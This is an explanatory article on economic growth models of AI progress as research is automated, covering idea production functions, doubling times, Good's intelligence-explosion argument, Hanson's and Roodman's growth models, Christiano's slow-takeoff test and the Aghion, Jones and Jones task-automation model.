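# Economic models of AI progress as people are gradually removed from AI research

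## How growth models describe research, automation and doubling times

Growth economists study why economies become richer over decades and centuries. Their standard explanation is technical progress, which they attribute to people researching better ways of doing things. Machines have long helped with research, and AI systems now write code and analyse results. Economists and AI researchers have therefore adapted the older growth equations to study how the pace of progress changes as machines do more of the research, and perhaps eventually all of it. They are most interested in research on AI itself, because it produces systems that are better at research. Depending on the values of a few parameters, progress in these models fades, continues at a steady rate, or keeps speeding up.

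### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and it takes the same time to double whether it is large or small. For slow growth, 70 divided by the yearly rate in percent comes close to that doubling time. For fast growth the shortcut gives times that are too short, and the exact formula is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction, so that 40 percent is 0.4.

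| Growth per year | Doubling time (exact) | Doubling time (rule of 70) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 35.0 years | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 14.0 years | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.7 years | 4.0 times |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 1.8 years | 29 times |

In rich countries, the technology that makes labour more productive has grown by roughly 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). When output and technology both grow at constant rates, economists call this balanced growth.

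AI software has improved far faster. One measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time for matching GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months. The yearly growth rate is 155 percent, which is too high for the rule of 70 to be accurate; it would give a doubling time of less than five and a half months. The measure is narrow because it covers only how well a model predicts text.

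In growth models, "exponential" means growing at a constant percentage rate, whether fast or slow, though in everyday speech it means very fast. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. Thorstad's example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

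No physical quantity reaches infinity, so the equation must stop describing the world by the finite date. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a hyperbola may have described it well for part of that time. A 1960 model extended the curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

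### The idea production function

To explain a growth rate, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the speed of technical progress from research effort, R, and the existing level of technology, A. The usual form goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. The change in A over a short time equals R to the power λ (lambda) times A to the power 1 minus β (beta):

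change in A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A constant in front, left out here, sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ × A^(−β).

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain the two exponents in *Estimating Idea Production*. λ is the return to adding research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, it increases progress by only 41 percent, because researchers get in each other's way. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology (A) advances. If β is zero, they become no harder to find, and if it is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the fish in the shallows are caught first and the rest are deeper and harder to fool.

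If β is above zero, steady progress needs growing research effort. Take λ and β both at 1, and a research staff that doubles its technology in one year. If the staff stays the same size, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. To keep up one doubling a year, the staff must double every year as well. In general technology doubles r times for each doubling of research effort, where

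r = λ / β

is the returns to research. Economists call growth of this kind semi-endogenous. Research inside the model produces it, but it lasts only while something outside the model, in the end the number of people, keeps the research effort growing.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is above zero. The paper compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose steeply while research productivity fell. The main example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, a team that could double chip density in two years in 1971 would have needed about 36 years to double it from its 2014 level.

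The same figures imply a high r. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. Dividing the first number by the second gives an r of about 5. So r can be well above one even in a field where ideas have become much harder to find.

Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by another in this way a naive method, suitable for rough estimates. The result depends heavily on what counts as research. Bloom and colleagues would have liked to include the falling price of light, but they saw no way to construct a data series covering all the research that contributed to it, including work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. A critic in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was originally, and the next doubling adds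 another 32 million times the original density, so the critic argues that we shouldn't expect it to take as few people as the first. This is a fair objection to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline, but it doesn't change the equation or the estimate of r.

### When machines do the research

If every human researcher leaves, machines do all the research. Their number grows with A, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when AI software becomes twice as efficient. A replaces R, and the growth rate of technology becomes A^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, three values of β give very different outcomes.

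| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Tenth | 0.5 months | 12 months | 512 years |
| Time for all ten | 40 months | 10 years | 1,023 years |

With β at 0.5, growth is hyperbolic, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in about 41 months. With β at 2, technology keeps improving forever by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Growth is exponential only at the boundary between these two patterns, where r is exactly one.

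Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding up elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. A 1 percent rise in A changes the speed of progress by 1 − β percent directly and adds λ percent through the extra machine researchers. The sum exceeds one exactly when r does. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Acceleration may not lead that far because elasticities can change, and research may speed itself up for some years and then slow when another input runs short. Experts still disagree about whether r is above or below one for AI software.

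### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The notion of machines that improve machines is older than the idea production function. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

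Whether machines that design better machines produce an intelligence explosion depends on how much better each is than the last and how long it takes to design. The argument for an explosion needs a premise that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns could make it false. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Diminishing returns are milder in the idea production function with β at 2, which has no ceiling, but a doubling there takes 512 years, and few people would call that an explosion.

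Some later versions of the argument include the missing premise in its strongest form. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work. Once AIs running on those computers do the work, the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the series ends after four years. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, so no doubling is harder than the one before. Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate.

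Thorstad argues that diminishing returns are normal in research and that anyone who expects an explosion needs strong evidence for an exception. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad also cites the chip figures, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. With an r of 5, which at λ = 1 means a β of 0.2, each doubling in Yudkowsky's series would still take only 57 percent as long as the last. Such a series would slow only because of something the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. Chalmers adds, in Good's favour, that proportionality has to hold only for enough steps to get far beyond human intelligence, not all the way to infinity.

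### Automation one task at a time

Automation usually happens piecemeal, though the algebra is easier if all researchers are replaced at once. Most later work starts from the model in economist Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which describes innovations that save labour and require more capital. In the model, production consists of many tasks. People do each task until someone invents a machine for it, after which either people or machines can do it. The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and it rises over time.

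Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a simple version in which output is technology times the product of all the tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its weight. With equal weights, and with K for machines and L for workers, this becomes

output = A × K^f × L^(1−f)

Firms build machines out of what the economy produces, so in the long run the stock of machines, K, grows as fast as output. With a fixed number of workers, output per worker then grows at g / (1 − f), where g is the growth rate of technology, A, and f is the share of tasks automated. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent a year with a third of tasks automated, 3 percent with two thirds and 10 percent with nine tenths.

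This model does not fit the historical record. Aghion and colleagues point out that automation has gone on for two centuries, yet growth rates and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One fix, used in Nakamura and Zeira's *Automation and Unemployment* (2018), is to assume that new tasks for people keep appearing as machines take over old ones. The other is to change how the tasks combine. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and multiplying the tasks together implicitly sets it to one.

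A small example shows how much σ matters. Suppose research consists of two tasks, writing code and deciding which experiments to run. Each task has one person, who produces one unit a day. Then a machine takes over the coding. If σ is one, total research is the square root of the product of the two outputs. If σ is one half, it is 2 divided by the sum of their inverses.

| Coding, units a day | Deciding, units a day | Research with σ = 1 | Research with σ = ½ |
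|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

With σ at one, more code always increases research, though by less and less. If σ is one half, adding code can never more than double total research, because deciding becomes a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so holds back everything else. At 100 units of code a day, doubling the code raises research from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling the deciding raises it to 3.92. It therefore matters what the displaced coder does next, since moving over to help decide would raise the ceiling on research from 2 to 4.

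If σ is above one, machines can do without the person altogether, because enough code makes up for a complete lack of decisions. Economists use values above or below one for different purposes. Trammell and Korinek report that σ is no greater than one for capital and labour in today's economy, and Aghion and colleagues treat a value below one as the natural case for research. Nakamura and Zeira need a value above one, because otherwise producers in their model would have no reason to take up new tasks. Economists have tried to estimate how much weak links limit output in practice from the record of past automation.

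### AI that could do research, AI that does it, and research without people

People use "automated research" for three different situations, and a good deal of argument comes from sliding between them.

Cunningham and colleagues define automatability as AI's ability to make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. They note that even when AI has this ability, slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing the research.

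Whether anyone uses the machine also depends on its price. In Zeira's model, producers buy it only where wages are high enough. A machine that does a job for $30 an hour would replace people who earn $40 an hour but not people who earn $20. Zeira found that highly productive countries therefore adopt such machines while others do not, which widens the gap between them. Nakamura and Zeira describe a feedback in which people in the remaining tasks work with more capital, their wages rise, and the next machine becomes worth buying. The automated share f includes only the tasks that machines actually do, so it can be well below the share that AI is able to do.

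Removing people from research entirely is a far stronger condition than using AI heavily. If σ is one half, machines are unlimited and researchers can move to whatever tasks are left, the formula of Aghion and colleagues limits research output to 1/(1 − f)² times its original level. The limit is 4 times with half the tasks automated, 100 times with 90 percent and 10,000 times with 99 percent. (With σ near zero, the limits are only 2, 10 and 100.) Gains of that size could transform a field, but they happen only once, and with σ below one the limit disappears only when f reaches 100 percent. Good's argument and the doubling times for machine researchers both assume that people have left entirely. Even then, progress speeds up only if r exceeds one, and the machines still need chips, experiments and data, any of which could become a bottleneck.

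## Hanson's model of machines taking over jobs one by one

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what happens to growth and wages when computers become cheap enough to do most human work. The main model leaves out research. Technology improves at rates Hanson sets in advance, so any acceleration comes only from computers replacing workers.

### Which jobs go to machines

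Hanson ranks all jobs by how much more productive people are than computers at each one. Computers do every job below a border, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up and the automated share f rises gradually, so the model has no single date when machine intelligence is invented.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson described the same ranking as a landscape. The sea covers the jobs that machines do better, and it rises as machines improve. If a wide plateau lies just above the shore, a small rise floods many jobs at once. Hanson expects such a plateau if the first capable machines are computer copies of human brains, since these would nearly match humans at almost everything.

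With H for human workers, M for computers, K for all other capital and A for general technology, the production equation is

output = A × H^h × K^k × M^m

The exponents are the weights of the inputs, and when computers take over a job, its weight moves from h to m. The growth rate follows in two steps. Other capital grows as fast as output, because people invest a steady fraction of what they produce. Spending on computers also grows as fast as output, but each dollar buys more of them every year, so their number grows faster, by the rate p at which their price falls. Putting both into the production equation gives

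growth of output = (growth of A + h × growth of H + m × p) / (1 − k − m)

Hanson sets k at 0.5, h at 0.25 and m at 0.02. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p 34.7 percent. Growth is then 2.07 / 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year. If machines take over all the work, h falls to zero, m rises to 0.27, and growth becomes 10.36 / 0.23, or 45 percent.

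These rates are continuously compounded, so 45 percent becomes 57 percent over twelve months. The first and last rows below are Hanson's two cases. The third is a variant in which customers still want some services from real people, so labour keeps a fifth of its original weight. The second row comes from the same formula.

| Automated share f | Growth rate (continuous) | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
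|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 16 years |
| 50% | 16% | 17% | 4.3 years |
| 81% | 31% | 36% | 27 months |
| 100% | 45% | 57% | 18 months |

The model's economy ends up growing somewhat faster than computers get cheaper. Most of the gain comes from replacing people, whose number grows by 1.5 percent a year, with machines, which can be built as fast as anyone wants.

The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that jobs multiply together (an elasticity of substitution of one), so the jobs left to people slow growth but never cap it. The second is that Hanson's weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, and growth in the last row is divided by the missing 0.23. When Hanson raises the weights by a fifth, and lowers the growth of general technology to keep the starting rate the same, the final doubling time drops from 18 months to less than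 six. If the weights added up to one, as growth economists often assume, there would be no steady rate and growth would keep accelerating. Hanson chose the lower total to be conservative, which makes the direction of the result fairly safe but doesn't make the 18-month figure reliable.

### Wages rise, then fall

A computer that does one job raises the value of the jobs that complement it, but it also competes with people who could do the same job. Hanson's example in IEEE Spectrum is the mass-produced car of the 1920s, which raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands.

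In the model, the wage equals what a computer earns multiplied by a person's advantage over a computer in the job at the border between human and machine work. What a computer earns falls with its price. Wages can still rise if the border moves quickly enough into jobs where people have a larger advantage. At first it does, and with Hanson's numbers wages grow by 2.8 percent a year, which is the growth rate of output minus that of population.

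The shift can happen quickly. Suppose a person's advantage over a machine is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one quarter of the way up. Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years if output per person grew by 22 percent a year. In that time, a person's advantage at the border between machine and human jobs triples while a computer's earnings fall to a quarter of their earlier level, so wages drop by about 25 percent even though output per person more than doubles.

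Once no jobs remain where people have a larger advantage over machines, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, and may end up below what a person needs to live on. Meanwhile, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. People who own a fixed share of the capital still get richer as fast as the economy grows, but those who live on wages share in that growth only if enough customers insist on human service, in which case wages rise with output again.

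### Technology that arrives from outside

In Hanson's model, computer prices halve every two years, however many computers the economy uses. The model doesn't include the work of designing chips, so even a hundredfold increase in machine workers doesn't speed up the next improvement. The growth rate therefore moves from one constant level to another. Hanson also assumes that new capital is productive as soon as it is bought and never wears out, and he leaves out new kinds of jobs.

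In one variation, progress responds to the economy. Technology improves with the total amount the economy has ever produced, and computers get cheaper with the total number ever in use. Hanson sets the strength of both effects to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Shifting weight from human labour to computers, so that labour's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.241, then cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is impossible. A model this sensitive to small changes is a poor forecasting tool, but it shows how much depends on whether technology responds to the economy. Improvement in this variation still comes from practice, and machines that do research appear only in later models such as that of Aghion, Jones and Jones.

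### Three eras of growth, and perhaps a fourth

Hanson expected readers to dismiss 45 percent growth, so he defended it with economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In each era, output doubles at a fixed interval until a faster mode of growth takes over. One version adds four exponential curves together. The other, which Hanson prefers, uses three and lets each transition be sharp or gradual.

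| Era | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, three curves combined |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if there is one | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

The last row assumes that the next era will be faster than industry by the same factor as some earlier era was faster than its predecessor. In the preferred version, those factors are about 150 to 250, and one of them compares foraging with the growth of animal brains. By 2008 Hanson used rounder doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, with speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. He gave the next doubling time as "a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months.

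Two or three past transitions are too few to extrapolate from with much confidence, and the preferred version has not done well. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold. The simpler sum of curves predicted 35-fold growth. The preferred fit also implies that output should have doubled roughly every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Part of that gap arises because Hanson's data include an allowance for better goods. The predictions of timing have done even worse. A projection from this work, cited in the 2001 paper, has the economy moving to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

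### A smooth curve through the same history

David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single accelerating curve to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, B, with random shocks that carry forward into later years. Growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. The median date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years.

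Hanson had also tried a hyperbola and found an average error of 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his model of eras. But the model of eras has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three, so we would expect the eras to fit more closely. Roodman's version of the hyperbola also gives probabilities, which can be used to check where it fails. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that when the model was fitted only to data from before each date, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than predicted. The industrial revolution therefore looks more like a sudden step than a point on a smooth curve, and recent growth doesn't look like the acceleration toward infinity that a hyperbola implies.

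Roodman supports the curve with theory as well as its fit to the data. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at one unit, and output is technology times the combined amount of the other three. If reinvestment doubles all four, output quadruples. With four times the output, reinvestment then adds four times as much to each input, so each triples from two units to six, and output rises ninefold. Growth speeds up because reinvestment improves technology along with the other inputs. On this view, a model has constant growth only if the modeller assumes it, as Hanson did in 2001 by fixing the rates at which technology improves. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse.

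Both fits depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced widely used population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The output figures, which Roodman takes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, are hardly better. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, another historian, Gregory Clark, called Maddison's estimates for the time before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly rose around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off jump explains this at least as well as a long-running hyperbola.

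Roodman had tested for bad data by scaling the oldest figures up or down by a factor of nearly three, with smaller changes for later ones, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This test covers errors that all point the same way, but not errors that change the shape of the curve, which are the ones Garfinkel has in mind. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, conceded in a reply to Garfinkel that a 50% error in the population estimate for 1 CE would wipe out the apparent acceleration over the next 1,500 years. But he added that the figures since 1500 are the best available, and that they show growth rising continuously, which a series of three exponentials fits badly. Roodman, in his own reply, granted that growth may come in bursts and that the bursts may be over. If they are not over, growth in bursts would lead to much the same result as a smooth curve, since an era in which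 the economy doubles in days could give way to the next within days.

We cannot tell from the early data whether growth accelerated in steps or along a smooth curve. Neither pattern explains what would cause another acceleration, and an exact date for one, such as 2047, deserves little weight.

### Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff

In 2018 Christiano used doubling times to define a "slow takeoff", meaning a gradual arrival of powerful AI. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* gives the definition as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, far faster than any growth on record for the world as a whole. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano sketches a path that meets this definition, with successive doublings that take 20, 10,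 5, 2 and 1 years. The last three take eight years in total.

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BCE and probably another before that, around the start of farming, but both fall in the period with the worst data. The industrial revolution was gradual by this standard. The test never applies to the economy in Hanson's 2001 model, because its doubling time stops falling at 18 months.

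The test mostly measures how fast AI's economic output grows once it is large enough to matter. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that world output is what people produce plus what AI produces. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the case in which AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Total output had already doubled over the previous four years, as AI grew from about 1 percent of human output to matching it and human output grew a little, so the takeoff counts as gradual. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, and no four-year doubling comes first.

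AI's abilities may not track economic output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that the technology could improve steadily for years but barely affect the economy until it was close to replacing people, when output would jump. Conversely, an AI company could automate its own research and make years of progress in months, while world output included only what it sold. A sector that makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year adds one percentage point to growth in its first year, and takes more than six years to match the rest of the economy. Someone watching only world output would see little sign of the research behind that sector's growth until most of those years had passed.

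## Aghion, Jones and Jones: automating the production of ideas

In Hanson's main model, machines take over ordinary jobs and nobody does research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which circulated in 2017 and came out in a book in 2019, lets machines take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. Most later models build on it. Unlike Hanson, Aghion and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution, σ, below one, so the tasks left to people can become weak links.

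### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while many services improve slowly and take up a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It occurs when σ is below one, because people then buy only a little more of a product when its price falls, so they spend less on it in total.

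The earlier example, in which a person decides on experiments and a machine writes the code, works the same way. With σ at one half, coding accounts for half the value of the research when each task produces one unit a day. That share falls to 9 percent when the machine produces ten units and to 1 percent when it produces a hundred, so further growth then depends almost entirely on better decisions.

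Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses computers as a real example. Although they are everywhere, information technology has accounted for only around 3 to 4.5 percent of value added since 1985, because its price fell so fast. Jones adds that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

Automation therefore pushes capital's share of income up because machines do more tasks, but also down because each automated task gets cheaper.

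### How continuing automation can give steady growth

Suppose that automation is the only form of technical progress and that σ is one half. Each automated task gets K/f machines, and each remaining task gets L/(1−f) workers. Output is then the inverse of a sum of inverses, which works out to

output = 1 / ( f²/K + (1−f)²/L )

The first term is the drag from the tasks that machines do, and the second is the drag from the tasks that people do.

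If the human share of tasks, 1−f, shrinks by 1 percent a year, its square shrinks by about 2 percent a year, and so does the human term if the number of workers is fixed. If the stock of machines grows by 2 percent a year, the machine term also shrinks by 2 percent a year once f is close to one and hardly changes. The whole sum then shrinks by 2 percent a year, so output grows by 2 percent. If people invest a constant fraction of that output, the stock of machines also grows by 2 percent, the rate assumed above. Capital's share of income is the machine term's share of the sum, which stays constant because both terms shrink at the same rate.

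The table shows such an economy from the point where people do half of all tasks. Capital is always worth three years' output, roughly the result of investing 21 percent of output each year while 5 percent of capital wears out.

| Year | Tasks left to people | Workers per remaining task (start = 1) | Output per person (start = 1) | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 92% |
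| 35 | 35% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 86% |
| 70 | 25% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 81% |
| 105 | 17% | 2.9 | 7.0 | 77% |
| 140 | 12% | 4.1 | 13.5 | 74% |

Growth stays between 1.8 and 2 percent a year, and labour's share of income levels off at two thirds, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. For other values of σ, the long-run growth rate is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks, divided by 1 − σ.

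Aghion, Jones and Jones were surprised to find that automation in their model works like an improvement in workers. It spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer, and when σ is below one, concentrating people has the larger effect.

The result holds only if the human share shrinks slowly enough and automation is the only source of progress. With the numbers above, people stop being the bottleneck when the human share shrinks by at least about 8 percent a year. Growth then stays at 16 percent, the fastest rate at which the economy can build machines, and labour's share of income falls toward zero even though some tasks always remain for people. In reality, machines also get better at tasks they already do, as when tractors replaced ploughs and then acquired GPS. If general technology improves as well and capital's share stays constant, output grows at the rate of technology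 plus f times the growth of capital, so growth rises as f does.

Aghion and colleagues also assume the pace of automation. Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura, in *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model*, instead let producers adopt machines as capital accumulates. In their model, growth still continues without any other technical progress, but wages stay constant, whereas in the table they rise almost as fast as output.

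### The same researchers on fewer tasks

For research, Aghion and colleagues keep the idea production function, with λ at one, and build research effort out of tasks in the same way as goods. As long as machines are plentiful, the growth rate of technology settles at

(growth in researchers + shrinkage of the human share / (1 − σ)) / β

Without automation, only the first term remains, and growth is semi-endogenous. Automation adds a second source of growth in research effort, which can keep technology improving even if the number of researchers never grows.

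Suppose σ and β are both one half and the research staff is constant. When the human share of research tasks halves, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and half as many tasks limit total output. Effective research therefore quadruples. Because β is one half, r is 2, so these two doublings of research produce four doublings of technology. If the human share starts at 50 percent and halves every 20 years, it falls to 25 percent after 20 years and about 6 percent after 60, while technology doubles every five years throughout. Without automation, the staff would have to double every ten years to produce the same growth.

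The pace of growth depends on how fast the human share shrinks, not on how small it has become. Growth therefore speeds up only if each halving of that share takes less time than the one before. Charles Jones suggests that something similar may explain 150 years of steady 2 percent growth, with electricity, engines and semiconductors keeping growth from slowing but not speeding it up. If so, steady growth in the past is weak evidence that automation has little effect.

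All this depends on machines staying plentiful, which requires β below one when the population and research staff are fixed. If β is above one, the economy builds machines too slowly to match people's growing output on the remaining tasks, and growth fades even as people hand over more of the research.

A single burst of automation, by contrast, speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose β is one and the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year, so technology does too. Then machines take over 90 percent of research tasks overnight, and the supply of machines is unlimited. With σ at one half, effective research rises a hundredfold, and technology's growth rate jumps to 200 percent a year. The rate falls to 68 percent after one year, 11 percent after ten years and 4 percent after 35 years. Eventually it returns to 2 percent, with technology 100 times as advanced as it would otherwise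 have been. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a lasting change in growth, but the temporary gains can be large. In this example, technology improves 23-fold in the first ten years.

If σ were one, the same burst would raise the growth rate permanently. If σ were above one, growth would explode under fairly general conditions even without further automation, which is one reason Aghion, Jones and Jones prefer a σ below one.

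### Routes to a singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth.

**Machines make all the goods.** Output is then technology, A, times the number of machines, and machines build more machines. The growth rate of output is

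growth of A + investment rate × A − depreciation rate

If investment and depreciation rates are the same as before, technology improves by 1 percent a year, and each machine initially produces its own value in a year, output grows by 17 percent a year at first and by 38 percent 70 years later, when A has doubled. This is a Type I explosion, and it can happen whatever the value of β. In a review of Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, the economist Philip Trammell points out that growth would rise without limit even if the population were constant and ideas kept getting harder to find, because technology would still improve forever, only more slowly. The demanding requirement is that machines must do every task if σ is below one.

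Seth Benzell, the second reviewer, objects to the assumption of a constant investment rate. If people save mainly out of wages when they are young, automation moves income from savers to older people who spend it, and output could fall. Trammell and Korinek agree that saving may fall, but calculate that under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, it can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Benzell's objection therefore applies more to the years of partial automation than to the final outcome.

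**Machines do all the research.** Suppose people still make the goods. Output grows with technology, and the stock of machines roughly follows output, so the growth rate of technology is roughly proportional to A^(1−β). If β is below one, this rate rises as technology advances and reaches infinity at a finite date. The condition that β is below one is the same as the earlier condition that r exceeds one, with λ set to one. Machine researchers multiply here because a richer economy builds more machines, whereas in the earlier model they multiplied because software became more efficient.

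The date could be far off. In a simplified version, in which machines grow exactly in step with technology, the time to infinity is 1/((1−β)g), where g is the initial growth rate of technology. If technology grows by 2 percent a year when the last researcher leaves, infinity is 100 years away with β at 0.5 and 500 years away with β at 0.9. The conditions for this route are hard to meet in the economy as a whole because, as Trammell notes, recent estimates suggest that ideas get harder to find too quickly. They look easier to meet in a field like computer chips, where the rough calculation from Bloom and colleagues' figures gives a β of about 0.2.

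**Machines do part of both.** If σ is exactly one, growth can explode while people still work in both sectors. When technology multiplies output one for one, the condition is

automated share of research / (human share of goods × β) > 1

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives an explanation based on feedback. Suppose machines do half the tasks in each sector and β is one half. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the stock of machines by 2 percent, because extra output pays for machines that produce more output. Each 1 percent increase in the stock of machines eventually raises technology by 1 percent. A 1 percent improvement in technology therefore leads to a 2 percent improvement in the next round, and each round is larger than the last.

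If machines do the same share of tasks in both sectors, the share at which growth explodes is β / (1 + β).

| β | r | Automated share above which growth explodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 83% |

None of these shares is close to 100 percent, so the condition on automation is mild. The condition on σ is strict, because if σ is even slightly below one, a fixed share of human tasks eventually stops the explosion.

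As both shares approach 100 percent, the left side of the condition grows without limit, so fully automating goods production and research causes a Type II explosion for any value of β. Trammell argues that this should have been the paper's headline result, and that the paper never quite states it. It is the more important result because it applies when machines can do everything people do and requires no assumption about how hard ideas are to find.

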